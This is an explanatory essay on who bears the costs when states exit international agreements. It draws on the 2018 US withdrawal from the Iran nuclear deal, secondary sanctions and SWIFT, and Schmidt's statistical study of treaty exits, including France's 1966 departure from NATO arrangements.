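# Asymmetric exit costs: who pays when powerful and weak states leave agreements

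## Leaving an agreement and who pays for it

When a state leaves an international agreement, either that state or the states that stay usually lose something. The state that leaves gives up the agreement's benefits and may face retaliation. In May 2018 the United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which limited Iran's nuclear programme, and within months Iran and the European companies that traded with it were losing far more than the United States was. This may be peculiar to the Iran deal, or it may reflect a general pattern in which a state loses little by leaving if it controls something the others cannot do without, and loses a lot if it depends on what others control.

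Exit, in the sense that matters for this question, is a state's open, declared departure from an agreement that other parties still keep. Secret cheating is a different act, since the cheat wants the others to go on believing that it complies. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer drew a similar line between leaving a treaty and breaking it. As Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, pointed out, most modern agreements contain a clause that lets a member leave lawfully and in public, often just by giving notice, and a state that uses it faces different reactions from a state that breaks its word. His examples already hint at an asymmetry. The United States quit two UN bodies, the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, in the 1970s and 1980s, used the loss of its money to press them to change, and later rejoined both. North Korea quit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and ended up isolated.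 (These are very different agreements, and North Korea's weapons programme had a lot to do with its isolation, so the pair proves little.)

### What the Iran deal exchanged

The agreement's full name is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran concluded it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union's foreign policy chief. In essence, it traded limits and inspections on Iran's nuclear work for relief from sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom often act together on Iran and are known as the E3.

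Most of the limits concern uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Low enrichment yields reactor fuel, and much higher enrichment yields material for a bomb. For 15 years under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, do so only at its Natanz plant, and hold less than 300 kg of the product. For ten years it would keep no more than 5,060 centrifuges (spinning machines) installed there to enrich uranium. It would also rebuild its heavy-water reactor at Arak so that the reactor would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor compliance. It would monitor key centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, well beyond the limits themselves.

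In return, the UN Security Council would end the sanctions it had imposed in a series of resolutions since 2006. The EU would drop its bans on Iranian oil, bank transfers, insurance and access to the financial messaging service SWIFT. The United States would stop applying many of its own sanctions, including those on oil purchases and Iran's car industry, but would keep those imposed over terrorism, human rights abuses and missile work. All this relief was to take effect when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done its part, which happened on 16 January 2016.

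The two sides made different kinds of concessions, and this mattered later. Much of what Iran gave up was physical and came early. In *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, written the day after the US announcement, Blanc and Walker (2018) quoted the British foreign secretary as saying that Iran had given up 95% of its low-enriched uranium, put two thirds of its centrifuges into storage and removed the core of its heavy-water reactor. The United States promised to keep refraining from sanctions, which a president could reimpose with a signature.

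He also had a strong argument that he could do so legally. The JCPOA was a political commitment, meaning the parties gave their word without making a treaty. In a 2015 letter, the State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. The letter appears in Weybrecht (2015), *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, which also explains the domestic law. Congress had never repealed the sanctions laws. President Obama had used his power under those laws to waive the sanctions, and a successor could decline to renew the waivers.

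The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which all 15 members supported, including the United States. The resolution was binding under international law, but on the reading that Weybrecht reports, it did not oblige the United States to lift its domestic sanctions.

The main text of the deal has a procedure for complaints but no withdrawal clause of the kind Helfer studied. A party that thought another was not performing could go to a Joint Commission of all the participants, then to foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board, with deadlines of a few weeks in all. If the complaint remained unresolved and the party thought it serious, it could stop performing its own commitments, or go to the Security Council and trigger "snapback", the return of the old UN sanctions without a veto. The United States left in 2018 without using this procedure, and Blanc and Walker noted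 that it had so far shown no intention of using snapback. It had also undertaken in the deal not to re-impose the sanctions it had lifted. So critics could call the departure a breach, and defenders could call it the end of a non-binding promise. The choice of label matters less for who bears the losses than the fact that the United States announced what it was doing and the others carried on. The EU said it was determined to preserve the deal, and Iran said it would keep to the nuclear limits for the time being while it saw what Europe, China and Russia could offer to replace what it had lost.

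### Why the administration left

President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, arguing mainly that it was a bad bargain. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) argued that Iran could comply in full and still come within a short time of being able to build a bomb, because the deal's limits would expire. He objected that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, and that the deal left out ballistic missiles and Iran's support for armed groups in the region while the end of sanctions gave the government money for both. He added that documents Israel had just published showed that Iran had lied about its past weapons work, and that other states in the region would race to get their own weapons if the deal stood.

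In the formal order of the same day, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Ceasing United States Participation*, Trump (2018) also complained about Iran's conduct. He stated that Iran had twice exceeded the deal's heavy-water limits in 2016 and had publicly refused the IAEA access to military sites. He recalled warning in January that the United States would leave unless the deal's flaws were fixed by 12 May.

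Some of this is hard to dispute, since the central enrichment limits did run out after ten or 15 years and the deal did not restrict missiles. The two sides were further apart on inspections. The deal included a 15-year mechanism for settling disputes over access, and the British foreign secretary described the inspections as the most intrusive ever devised. Not every advocate of pressure on Iran thought that leaving was necessary. *Iran Could Benefit From the Brewing U.S.-Europe Nuclear Deal Dispute*, a commentary in Fortune (Ben Taleblu and Cianciolo, 2018), argued that Washington had had ample authority to increase financial pressure without violating the deal, and could have avoided a quarrel with Europe.

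The administration said it wanted a larger agreement. Trump said that Iran's leaders would eventually want a new deal and that he was ready to make one. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026), Iran did not negotiate an expanded accord during Trump's first term, and it has exceeded the original deal's nuclear limits since 2019.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

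A US withdrawal from an agreement could harm a company in Lyon through secondary sanctions. Primary sanctions are bans that a state places on its own citizens, firms and territory. Secondary sanctions are penalties that it threatens against foreign firms for dealing with the sanctioned country, even if those dealings do not involve the sanctioning state. These penalties can include a freeze on a firm's assets in the United States, a ban on Americans doing business with it, and limits on its use of the American financial system.

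A hypothetical French company that builds presses for car factories signs a written contract in 2017, in euros, to supply six presses to an Iranian carmaker. The company has no American owners or staff, and no American bank handles the money, so US primary sanctions do not apply to it. US secondary sanctions on Iran's car industry would apply, but the United States has stopped applying them under the deal.

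The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, published guidance on the day of the announcement and expanded it in August. Its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018) divides the returning sanctions into two groups. Sanctions on cars, metals and trade in Iran's currency would return after a 90-day wind-down ending on 6 August, and those on oil, shipping, insurance and dealings with Iran's central bank after 180 days, on 4 November. Suppose the company has delivered three presses by July. It may still collect payment for them after August if ownership of the goods has passed, the buyer is not on the US blacklist, and the payment does not involve Americans or the US financial system. If it ships the other three in October, it risks US sanctions, although the EU has no objection to the sale.

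So the company probably stops at three, losing half the contract and whatever it hoped to sell in later years. Ben Taleblu and Cianciolo expected private European firms in general to reason this way, since the Iranian market is tiny next to the American one. If the company had made medical devices, it could have kept selling as long as it avoided blacklisted banks and the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force.

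An American maker of the same presses loses nothing, because the primary embargo stayed largely in force throughout the deal and already barred it from selling them to Iran. American businesses gained only licences to sell passenger aircraft, permission for their foreign subsidiaries to trade with Iran, and permission to import Iranian carpets and food. The rest of the relief went to foreigners. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *United States exits Iran nuclear deal reinstating sanctions*, the nuclear-related sanctions that the United States had lifted were secondary ones, which apply to non-Americans whether or not a transaction touches the United States. So when the United States withdrew the relief, it took it mostly from foreigners. This partly explains the lopsided losses of 2018 without any appeal to reputation or diplomacy.

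### The ledger

Determining who bore the losses from an exit requires separating two kinds of cost. The exit cost is what the leaving state loses by leaving. A shifted cost is what the remaining parties or their firms lose because another state left. The exit cost has four parts.

| Entry | Who bears it | What would count in the Iran case |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits forgone | The United States | Nuclear limits and inspections, once Iran stops keeping to them; aircraft sales |
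| Retaliation | The United States | European laws against compliance with US sanctions; trade complaints |
| Lost cooperation | The United States | Allies and rivals less willing to join its next sanctions or its next agreement |
| Later consequences | The United States | Harmful events years afterwards that the exit made more likely |
| Shifted costs | Iran, European firms and other remaining parties | Lost oil sales, cancelled contracts, closed bank channels |

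The largest number in the Iran case, in the bottom row, is Iran's own loss, which people easily misread as part of what the United States paid for leaving. Damage to Iran's economy was the purpose of the policy. According to a White House fact sheet on the decision, the sanctions would target energy, petrochemicals and finance to press the government to change its behaviour. Trump's memorandum instructed officials to arrange the wind-down so that the financial burden fell "primarily onto Iran or the Iranian counterparty". The Congressional Research Service records that officials later cited Iran's worsening economic indicators as evidence that the strategy was working, so the administration would have counted Iran's loss as a gain.

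The losses of European firms are a slightly different case. US officials did not announce any aim of impoverishing French press-makers, and the rule on collecting old debts was meant to let foreign suppliers be paid in full for goods they had already delivered. But secondary sanctions work by making foreign firms give up business, so the loss of future sales was part of the method.

Iran's losses also do not directly show what a weak state loses by leaving, because Iran was one of the parties that stayed in 2018. The case tests one half of the supposed rule, that a powerful state loses little by leaving. Testing the other half requires cases in which a dependent state left.

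How much the United States lost by leaving also depends on the period counted. Because Iran at first kept to the limits, the United States went on benefiting from the nuclear restrictions without giving what it had promised in return. Up to the end of 2018, it had lost almost none of the agreement's benefits. The losses look larger if the count runs past 2019, when Iran began to exceed the limits. If it runs to the war that began in February 2026, they could look much larger or not, depending on how much of that war one attributes to the exit.

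The other difficulty is that the cost of leaving depends on what would have happened had the state stayed, and people disagreed about that from the first day. The benefits forgone were close to worthless if Trump was right that the deal would have led to an Iranian bomb and a regional arms race, but very valuable if the British foreign secretary was right about the inspections. If leaving is compared with the third course that Ben Taleblu and Cianciolo described, more pressure from inside the deal, the quarrel with Europe also counts as a cost.

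There are two main views of who bears the cost when a powerful state leaves an agreement. One is that a state that controls a chokepoint, a node in an economic network that others cannot easily avoid, can leave at almost no cost to itself, because firms and governments that disapprove must still adapt to its decision. The other is that powerful states do bear costs, but later and less visibly, as other states become warier of agreements with them, help them less, and look for ways around the chokepoint.

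## The case that leaving is nearly free for a state that controls a chokepoint

States often stay in agreements they dislike because they need something from the other members. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it needed foreign banks and companies to stop dealing with Iran, but the European governments in the deal wanted them to continue. The banks and companies mostly stopped. A state that can get that result over other governments' objections has much less to fear from leaving an agreement with them.

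In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global business networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch others or cut them off. The title is their name for this practice. A state that controls a chokepoint others depend on is dominant in this limited sense, even if it is not especially strong otherwise.

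They did not claim that such a state loses little by leaving an agreement, which is an inference from their mechanism. They were writing about coercion in general, and they warned that heavy use of these hubs could drive others away from them. Knudsen (2020), in *The weaponisation of the US financial system*, comes close to the stronger claim. He wrote that Washington broke the deal knowing that this would harm its relations with Europe, and that Europe's countermeasures were weak. But he was advising Europe on how to resist, and he did not claim that the United States had lost nothing. The Trump administration may have held the view more firmly than any scholar. The political scientist Drezner wrote in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that the US government had been acting as if this kind of leverage were everywhere.

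### How a network grows a hub

Farrell and Newman describe a network as a set of nodes, such as banks, with ties between them. New nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many ties, because a service is more useful when more people use it. Small early differences therefore grow, and most traffic ends up passing through a few well-connected nodes.

The financial messaging service SWIFT is their main example. In the early 1970s banks sent each other payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The New York bank now called Citibank built its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. European banks and Citibank's American rivals worried about depending on a competitor, so a group of them set up SWIFT in 1973 as a cooperative based in Belgium. When SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. In 1997 the European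 Commission decided that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open itself to more kinds of institution, which brought in more users. By 2016 banks had come to depend on SWIFT, which served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its link to every member that stays, and a rival service is of little use until thousands of banks move to it at about the same time. The dollar is similarly hard to abandon. Knudsen put its share at roughly 60% of the world's currency reserves and 40% of cross-border transactions. Banks settle dollar payments with each other largely through institutions in the United States, a process known as dollar clearing.

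This differs from ordinary trade dependence. If Iran had relied on American banks only for their size, it could have replaced them with French or Japanese ones when the United States shut it out. But those banks also need dollar clearing and SWIFT, so they have to consider how the United States would respond if they served Iran. Drezner argues more generally that a country has more ways out of a lopsided relationship with one partner than out of a network that all its possible partners use.

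Farrell and Newman argue that authority over a hub gives a state two kinds of power. One is the "panopticon effect", the power to watch what passes through the hub, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury issued legal demands for SWIFT's records, a copy of which SWIFT kept in Virginia, and used them to trace terrorist money. The other is the "chokepoint effect", the power to deny others the use of the hub or penalise them for using it. In principle, the first power helps with the second, since a state that can see payments is more likely to catch forbidden ones.

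To use either power, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies at home that can act on that jurisdiction. A state can have the first without the second. The United States hosts much of the internet's infrastructure and many of its largest companies, and it used them extensively for surveillance. But it had few legal means of making those companies shut out other countries, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests, so it mostly did not use them as a chokepoint. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union's financial regulation is fragmented, and the EU has no equivalent of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. Farrell and Newman observed that the EU had managed to control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, under pressure from the United States.

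In finance, the United States met both conditions. OFAC dates from 1950, and Congress gave the government new legal powers after 2001. In 2018, according to Knudsen, OFAC added 1,478 names to its blacklist, more than twice the highest figure under any earlier president.

### From May 2018 to May 2019

The sanctions that President Trump brought back in May 2018 took a year to reach full strength, but they began to have an effect almost at once. One reason is that OFAC published guidance on the day of the announcement saying that, when deciding whom to penalise later, it would check whether a firm had taken on new business with Iran during the wind-down periods. If a firm used those months to make last-minute sales, they could be used as evidence against it.

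The first group of sanctions, which returned on 7 August, also covered Iran's purchases of dollar banknotes, its trade in gold and its government debt. The second group, which returned with the oil sanctions on 5 November, also covered anyone (in practice, SWIFT) who provided specialised financial messaging to Iran's central bank and certain other Iranian banks.

SWIFT had disconnected Iranian banks once before. In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved a measure that would have let the government sanction SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear work, banned messaging services for the targeted banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later insisted that any nuclear deal remove such sanctions. SWIFT reconnected a number of the banks in February 2016, soon after the deal took effect, according to Euromoney's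 *Banking*.

In 2012 the United States and the EU both wanted Iran off the system. Farrell and Newman thought that the United States might have had difficulty acting alone if the EU had firmly opposed it, because SWIFT is mainly in Europe. In 2018 the EU did oppose it. According to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018), the US government told SWIFT that it could face sanctions itself if it did not comply, while the EU tried to use a law of its own to forbid compliance. SWIFT announced on 5 November that it was suspending some Iranian banks, and explained this only as a step to protect the stability of the financial system. A company under European law, with its headquarters in Europe, had followed American policy against the EU's wishes. (It suspended certain banks rather than all of them, so the break was less complete than it might have been.)

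Oil should have been the hardest part of Iran's economy to sanction, because Farrell and Newman themselves say that the oil market has many sellers and no single point of control, so a state cannot easily weaponize it. The United States targeted Iran's oil by threatening buyers who dealt with the national oil company and banks that handled money for the central bank. Even so, it moved in stages, and its waivers let eight economies keep buying Iranian oil for a time, as JURIST's *US to end sanction waivers for countries importing Iranian oil* (2019) reported. The largest buyers were China, India and three American allies, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, according to Dawn's *Trump ends all waivers over Iran oil* (2019).

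In April 2019 the administration announced that it would not renew the waivers expiring in early May and that it aimed to bring Iran's oil exports to zero. The White House also said that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would work with the United States to keep the market supplied. A sharp rise in the oil price would have been a real exit cost, paid by American drivers among others. The United States could coerce Iran's customers without their governments' consent, but it relied on the Saudi and Emirati governments to help prevent that rise.

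### Why a company leaves

Let B be the profit the company expects from its Iranian business, p its estimate of the chance that the United States will penalise it for staying, and L what it would lose if that happened. The company stays only if B is greater than p × L, which means p must be lower than B / L.

The French oil company Total is the best-documented case, because it published most of the considerations behind its decision. In July 2017 it signed a contract with the Chinese company PetroChina to develop part of South Pars, a gas field in Iran. The Energy Year reported that Total had pledged an initial $1 billion. On 16 May 2018, eight days after the United States announced its withdrawal from the JCPOA, Total said it would wind the project down by 4 November unless it received a US waiver protecting it from secondary sanctions. Total's *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018) lists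 what the company stood to lose. US banks took part in more than 90% of its financing operations, US investors held more than 30% of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project so far, and it said that leaving would not change its production growth target.

Total did not publish an estimate of B or L, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the project would have earned $500 million over its life, which is B. Suppose a penalty would have forced Total to sell its American assets quickly at half their value, losing $5 billion, and to pay half a percentage point more on $30 billion of debt for ten years, which adds $1.5 billion. L is then $6.5 billion, and B divided by L is a little under 8%. Total would stay only if it thought the chance of a penalty was below that. Doubling the project's profit would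 raise the threshold to about 15%. A large company openly running a gas project in Iran could hardly have thought the risk was that low.

For ordinary exporters, the calculation is often worse. Knudsen compares the US economy, at nearly €20 trillion, with Iran's, at €390 billion. A firm whose profits were proportional to the size of each economy would earn about 50 times as much in the United States, so a 2% annual chance of losing a year's American profit would cancel out its annual profit from Iran.

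This helps explain why the United States lost so little by making the threat. Cutting Total off would have hurt the American investors who owned almost a third of the company and the American banks that lent to it, so the United States might well have hesitated. But at a threshold of 8%, a firm leaves even if it thinks the United States will probably back down, and once the firm leaves, the United States doesn't have to carry out the threat.

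The threat was believable partly because of the French bank BNP Paribas's punishment in 2014. According to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the bank admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba that were under US sanctions, and removing their names from payment messages to hide them. It agreed to pay $8.97 billion in all, to part with 13 employees, and to stop clearing dollars for a year in the business lines most involved. The penalty was about as large as the payments themselves and far larger than anything the bank could have earned on them. If it had charged 1%, for example, it would have made $88 million, and the business would have been worth the risk only if the chance of getting caught was below about 1%.

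US law applied to the BNP Paribas payments in the ordinary way, rather than through secondary sanctions, because they went through the United States. The bank had also concealed them. Most of the money was Sudanese, and only a little over $650 million involved entities tied to Iran. A bank that openly handled a euro payment from Tehran to Lyon in 2018 would have been in a different legal position, but it would have known that the US authorities were willing to take almost $9 billion from a major European bank and restrict its access to dollars.

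Banks matter most because companies with no American business still need them. Suppose the hypothetical French press-maker also sells nothing in America. It has little to lose from the United States directly, so L is close to zero and by the formula it should stay. But suppose its customer owes it €6 million for three more presses, and its bank, which has an American branch, would charge 0.5%, or €30,000, to handle the payment. Even if the worst penalty the bank could imagine were €100 million, it should refuse unless it put the chance of that penalty below three in ten thousand. The bank refuses, and the press-maker cannot get paid.

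Firms also find it hard to be sure that a transaction has no American connection. Knudsen describes a Swiss company that ran a lost-luggage system for two Iranian airlines and paid $7.8 million to settle with OFAC because its servers were in Atlanta. This uncertainty affects even trade that the sanctions allow. Food and medicine were exempt, but Knudsen found that European firms were reluctant to supply medical goods because the profit was small and any mistake could be expensive.

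### Why Europe could not make the United States pay

The European governments had two obvious responses. They could order their companies to ignore the American sanctions, or they could punish the United States. (Building a way to trade around the dollar, as they attempted with the company INSTEX, was slower.)

They tried the first through the blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European firms to comply with certain US sanctions. The EU extended it in 2018 to cover the new ones. Knudsen judged it ineffective, and noted that the US Treasury did not usually accept such laws as a defence. Governments may also be reluctant to enforce the statute, because it means fining their own companies for giving up Iranian business they have already lost. The Commission and the European Parliament also wanted the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the EU's member states, to finance projects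 in Iran, but the bank declined because it feared losing access to American capital markets.

Punishing the United States would have meant risking a large trading relationship to protect a small one. Knudsen puts the EU's trade with Iran at €24 billion in 2017 and its trade with the United States at more than €1 trillion in 2019. A tariff war that reduced trade with the United States by 3% would have done more damage than losing all trade with Iran. Financial retaliation was even less practical, since European banks relied on the same hubs. Farrell and Newman wrote that European states, on the whole, gained more than they lost from American dominance of these networks, so they had good reason to keep the system even though they objected to the American withdrawal in 2018.

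But Europe has resisted successfully before. In 1982 President Reagan imposed sanctions on European companies that were helping to build a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher's government used a British law to order firms to carry on, other European governments also signalled defiance, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. In 1998 the United States agreed to waive sanctions over Cuba, Iran and Libya in return for the EU dropping a case at the World Trade Organization.

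Someone who thinks a state that controls a chokepoint loses little by leaving can reply that these disputes came before the United States had learned to use its financial hubs. The modern form of secondary sanctions, with close oversight of the global payment system, dates from the Obama administration, and the power of financial sanctions surprised even Treasury officials.

That reply is fairly convincing about banks. But the governments of 1982 were also more willing to fight, and Iran in 2018 was a small market. Knudsen thought that secondary sanctions on Russia or China would harm Europe far more, and a Europe with more at stake might resist more.

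Boeing lost its aircraft sales to Iran, as did its European rival Airbus, and Knudsen suggests that Washington's readiness to accept such losses made its threats more credible. The events of 2018 support at most the claim that leaving was nearly free, and only if one stops counting costs around the spring of 2019.

### What has to stay true

A state that controls a hub loses little by leaving an agreement only while the others have no substitute for the hub. Farrell and Newman expected states to stay in a network only as long as leaving would hurt them more than staying, and thought America's West European allies were the most able to build an alternative. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, was already calling for European payment channels in August 2018. Drezner adds that hubs like SWIFT and the dollar system grew partly because nobody had yet thought of using them as weapons, so governments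 had little reason to be wary of them. Governments become warier each time a hub is used that way. How quickly they can replace one depends on the technology, since a network that needs enormous fixed investment is harder to displace than one that a new invention could overtake.

The leaving state also needs its opponents to have no chokepoint of their own, or to be afraid to use it. Iran lies on the Strait of Hormuz, which carries most of the Gulf's oil exports, including much of the Saudi and Emirati oil that was supposed to replace Iran's. Iran did not close the strait in 2018 or 2019, and doing so would have blocked its own remaining exports and risked a war. If Washington had expected Iran to close it, ending the oil waivers would have looked much riskier.

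A state benefits immediately from using a chokepoint, while others take years to adapt. When China withheld exports of rare earths (metals used in electronics and magnets) from Japan in 2010, it seems to have got its way, but Drezner notes that in the long run this weakened its ability to coerce others. Similarly, US action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE prompted China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. A state can also gain little from leaving an agreement, even when it loses little by doing so. Drezner thought that the Trump administration's coercion had brought "a paltry return" while badly damaging America's appeal abroad.

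The first delayed harm from leaving the Iran deal came quickly. By July 2019, about two months after the oil waivers ended, Iran was stockpiling and enriching uranium beyond the deal's limits. Knudsen blames this largely on Europe's feeble efforts to save the deal. But those efforts were feeble mainly because European banks and companies would not risk their American business. The pressure that let the United States leave with little immediate harm to itself therefore also removed Iran's reason to keep complying.

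## The case that powerful states pay in lost cooperation

People who think powerful states lose by leaving agreements expect other governments to become less willing to make the next agreement, or to ask for more in return, as Iran did when it later demanded guarantees against a second American exit. This matters because some of what powerful states want, such as inspections or joint sanctions, usually depends on other governments agreeing to it. A state that controls a chokepoint can frighten a foreign bank into dropping a customer, but it's much harder to frighten a foreign government into signing a treaty.

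The argument is clearest for agreements like the Iran deal, in which one side makes concessions early and receives its benefits over time. Suppose a government must give up something worth 100 now in return for benefits worth 20 a year for ten years. If it is sure that the other side will stay, the benefits are worth 200 and it signs. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the other side will leave, ending the benefits, they are worth about 117 on average and it still signs. At a one-in-five chance they are worth about 71, and it refuses unless the other side raises the yearly benefit to about 28. So if a state's exit raised its partners' estimate from one in ten to one in five, that state would either lose the next deal or have to offer about 40% more in yearly benefits to get it.

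In its strongest form, the argument holds that a state that leaves an agreement gets less cooperation in every later negotiation with any government that noticed the exit. A large state negotiates with almost everyone, so it would lose cooperation more often than a small one. Sceptics reply that exits are mostly a symptom of changes in a state's leaders or interests, and that the state would have cooperated less afterwards even if it had stayed. One case can't settle this, because nobody can see what would have happened without the exit.

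### Counting treaties before and after an exit

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) tried to settle the question using the UN's public register of treaties from 1945 to 2010, which holds 2,579 multilateral treaties with at least one ratification and 1,430 withdrawals from them. Many of the withdrawals were friendly, as when all the members agreed to end an old treaty. In 572 cases one state left while others remained bound, which is what exit means here. Schmidt focused on the first such exit from each treaty, 222 in all, because one exit often prompts others and the remaining members may expect the later ones.

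To measure cooperation, he counted how many of the leaver's existing treaties each other state ratified each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada scores four towards the United States. The count depends on what other states choose to do, since the leaver joined those treaties earlier.

Schmidt uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change among states that remain in a treaty after another leaves with the change among states that were never in it. He illustrates the method with seven imaginary states, A to G. State C leaves a treaty that A and B also belong to. D, E, F and G are not in that treaty but share some other treaty with C.

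| | Treaties joined with C before the exit, per state | After the exit, per state | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the treaty C left (A and B) | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Non-members (D, E, F and G) | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −0.5 |

Members and non-members both joined fewer treaties with C after the exit, perhaps because there were fewer new treaties to join. The drop was half a treaty larger per member than per non-member, and this difference is the estimated effect of the exit.

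The comparison is valid only if members and non-members would have moved in parallel without the exit. Schmidt paired each member with up to five non-members that had a similar record of joining treaties with the leaver over the previous four years and were similar in trade, power and level of democracy. He then reran the analysis with false exit dates up to five years before the real ones. If members had already been drifting away from the leaver, the false dates would also have produced a fall.

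With the real dates, over the seven years starting with the year of exit, members joined an average of 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver than comparable non-members did. (Schmidt's summary for the journal rounds this to 7–8%.) The gap was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% four years after it. In Schmidt's data, the average treaty has about 25 members, and each joins 2.1 treaties a year with the leaver. Together they would normally deposit 368 ratifications over seven years, but after an exit they deposit about 339. The false dates produced no consistent fall, which is decent evidence that exits don't only reflect a decline already under way.

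Schmidt found no change in non-members' behaviour that he could distinguish from chance. This is a problem for the strongest form of the argument. Withdrawals are public, so if governments simply revised their estimate of a state's reliability, non-members should have done so too. Schmidt argues that only members have a promise to them broken, have to defend the treaty in public afterwards, and suffer the practical losses. He points to reactions when the United States left the Iran deal in May 2018. The other parties expressed disappointment and recommitted themselves to the deal, and Iran's president declared that the United States had destroyed mutual trust. Among non-members, Japan said only that it would be discouraging if the exit made the deal hard to continue, and Australia's prime minister regretted the decision and added that Trump had long promised it.

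### How much 7.9% is worth

If only the states left behind react, a state with very many partners may lose little. The United States deals with about 190 other states. If it left a treaty with 25 other members, and all its partners ratified treaties at Schmidt's average rate, a 7.9% fall in ratifications among those 25 would be a fall of about 1% across all 190. If it left a treaty that nearly every state belongs to, the 7.9% fall would apply to almost all its partners and amount to about 220 fewer ratifications over seven years.

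Only six states remained in the Iran deal. At the same rates, they would have deposited 88 ratifications over seven years, and the exit would have prevented about seven of them. Even that may be too many, because Schmidt found no statistically significant effect for treaties with fewer than 19 members. The estimate is also rough because his data cover only registered treaties, while the Iran deal was a political commitment. The data end eight years before the exit and include only nine first exits from security treaties.

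Ratifications are also a crude unit, because a fisheries protocol counts for as much as an arms control treaty, and a state that ratifies a treaty with 100 members isn't cooperating with the United States in particular. But the count misses some losses too. It doesn't capture agreements that the leaver still obtains on worse terms, like the one in the example that cost 40% more. The register omits states that stop complying without giving notice. Only two of the 222 exits broke the treaty's own rules for leaving, so Schmidt thinks he is probably underestimating the damage.

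After a state left an economic or security treaty, the other members joined it in fewer treaties of every kind, including those on human rights and the environment. After exits from human rights or environmental treaties, the decline was mostly limited to those subjects. The spillover from economic and security exits weakened when Schmidt removed treaties that fell into both groups. The overall decline in cooperation was strongest after the Cold War, and he could not detect it before about 1980 with one of his two statistical methods.

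He also found that the fall was about the same whether or not the leaving state changed its leader within six years. This would suggest that President Biden's arrival in 2021 did not by itself restore whatever trust the United States had lost by leaving the Iran deal in 2018.

### France after 1966

Schmidt's one detailed case suggests the opposite about new leaders. In March 1966 President de Gaulle announced that France was leaving the NATO agreement that governs allied troops stationed in member countries. This shifted costs onto the 13 other parties, which stayed. They had to move the alliance's headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the US defence secretary estimated that getting American forces out of France would cost between $175 million and $275 million.

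President Johnson saw the danger of a feud and ordered American officials to be polite to the French and avoid reprisals, but the officials were still angry. When de Gaulle told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops had to leave, Rusk asked whether that included the dead in the military cemeteries. Senior American and West German officials then pressed for harsher terms for the French troops stationed in Germany. Britain used France's isolation to revive its bid to join the European Economic Community, and the United States used it to push through a round of world trade negotiations. From 1966, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France relative to other states.

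States outside NATO mostly kept quiet. Schmidt searched two months of *The Japan Times* and found 46 articles on France and NATO but no statement on the crisis by a Japanese official. But the Soviet ambassador in Paris said Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. The Soviet Union evidently cared more about splitting its rivals than about whether France kept its word.

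By 1972 NATO members were joining treaties with France as often as before. De Gaulle had died in 1970, and France's allies had widely believed they could wait for him to go. Schmidt treats this recovery as an exception, since new leaders made no difference in the wider data. It may be one, but we know more about this case than any other, and a determined leader might well accept a loss that lasts about six years. France had a seat on the UN Security Council and its own nuclear weapons, but it had no chokepoint in the sense used here. Its allies found a new site in Belgium for their headquarters.

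### Whether strong states pay less than weak ones

Schmidt estimated the effects of exit separately for major powers, as defined by a standard political science list, and for all other states. The remaining treaty members reduced cooperation in both cases, and by more when a major power left. He suggests that major powers' exits attract more attention, which draws the remaining members into a more public quarrel. Non-members also seem to have cut back slightly after a major power left, but not after other exits. He concluded that "Power is no panacea", and his results are the most direct evidence against the idea that strong states leave without consequences.

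One reason for caution is that one of the tests with false dates showed some sign that members had begun to pull away from major powers four years before the exit, although the others did not. Another is that a larger percentage fall can do less harm. If 25 states each become a little less willing to sign treaties with the United States, it still has many other ways to get what it wants from them, including the threats that worked on European banks in 2018. A small state that relies on the same 25 states for loans and market access may suffer more from a smaller fall. Schmidt measured how other states behaved after an exit, but not how much the leaver depended on them, which is where a dominant state's advantage is supposed to lie.

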